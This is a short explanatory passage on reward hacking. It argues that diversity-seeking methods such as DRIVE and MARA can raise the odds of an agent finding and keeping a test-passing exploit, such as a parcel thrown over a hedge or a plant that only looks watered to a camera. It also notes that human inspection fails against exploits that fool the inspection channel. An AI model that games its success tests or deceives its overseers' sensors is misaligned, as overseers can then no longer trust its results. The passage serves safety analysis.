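Searching for diverse successes can make errors in the test for success more dangerous. A method such as DRIVE rewards successes that differ from the rest. If the test wrongly counts throwing a parcel over a hedge as a delivery, a policy that does this gets the task reward plus an extra reward for differing from policies that carry the parcel to the door.

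Suppose one in a hundred distinct ways of passing a test is an exploit. A single policy drawn at random from them has a 1% chance of being an exploit. A repertoire of fifty drawn the same way has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of containing at least one. If the agent then tries all fifty and keeps the one that scores highest on the same faulty test, it may well keep an exploit.

GX-Chen and colleagues' method MARA aims to make all successful solutions equally likely, which can also remove the protection a quantiliser provides. If a model solves a task honestly 99.9% of the time and by an exploit 0.1% of the time, and both pass the test, making them equally likely makes the exploit 500 times as common. A quantiliser that keeps the best half could at most double the exploit's probability.

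The same repertoire is useful if a person inspects it before the agent uses it. A policy that leaves the parcel in the hedge is easy to notice among fifty deliveries, and the person can remove it and correct the test. A person made a similar choice for Armstrong and colleagues' agent, between the coin and the wall, from one picture of each. But inspection works only if the exploit looks wrong. A policy that only makes a tomato plant look watered to the agent's camera would pass an inspection that relied on that camera.
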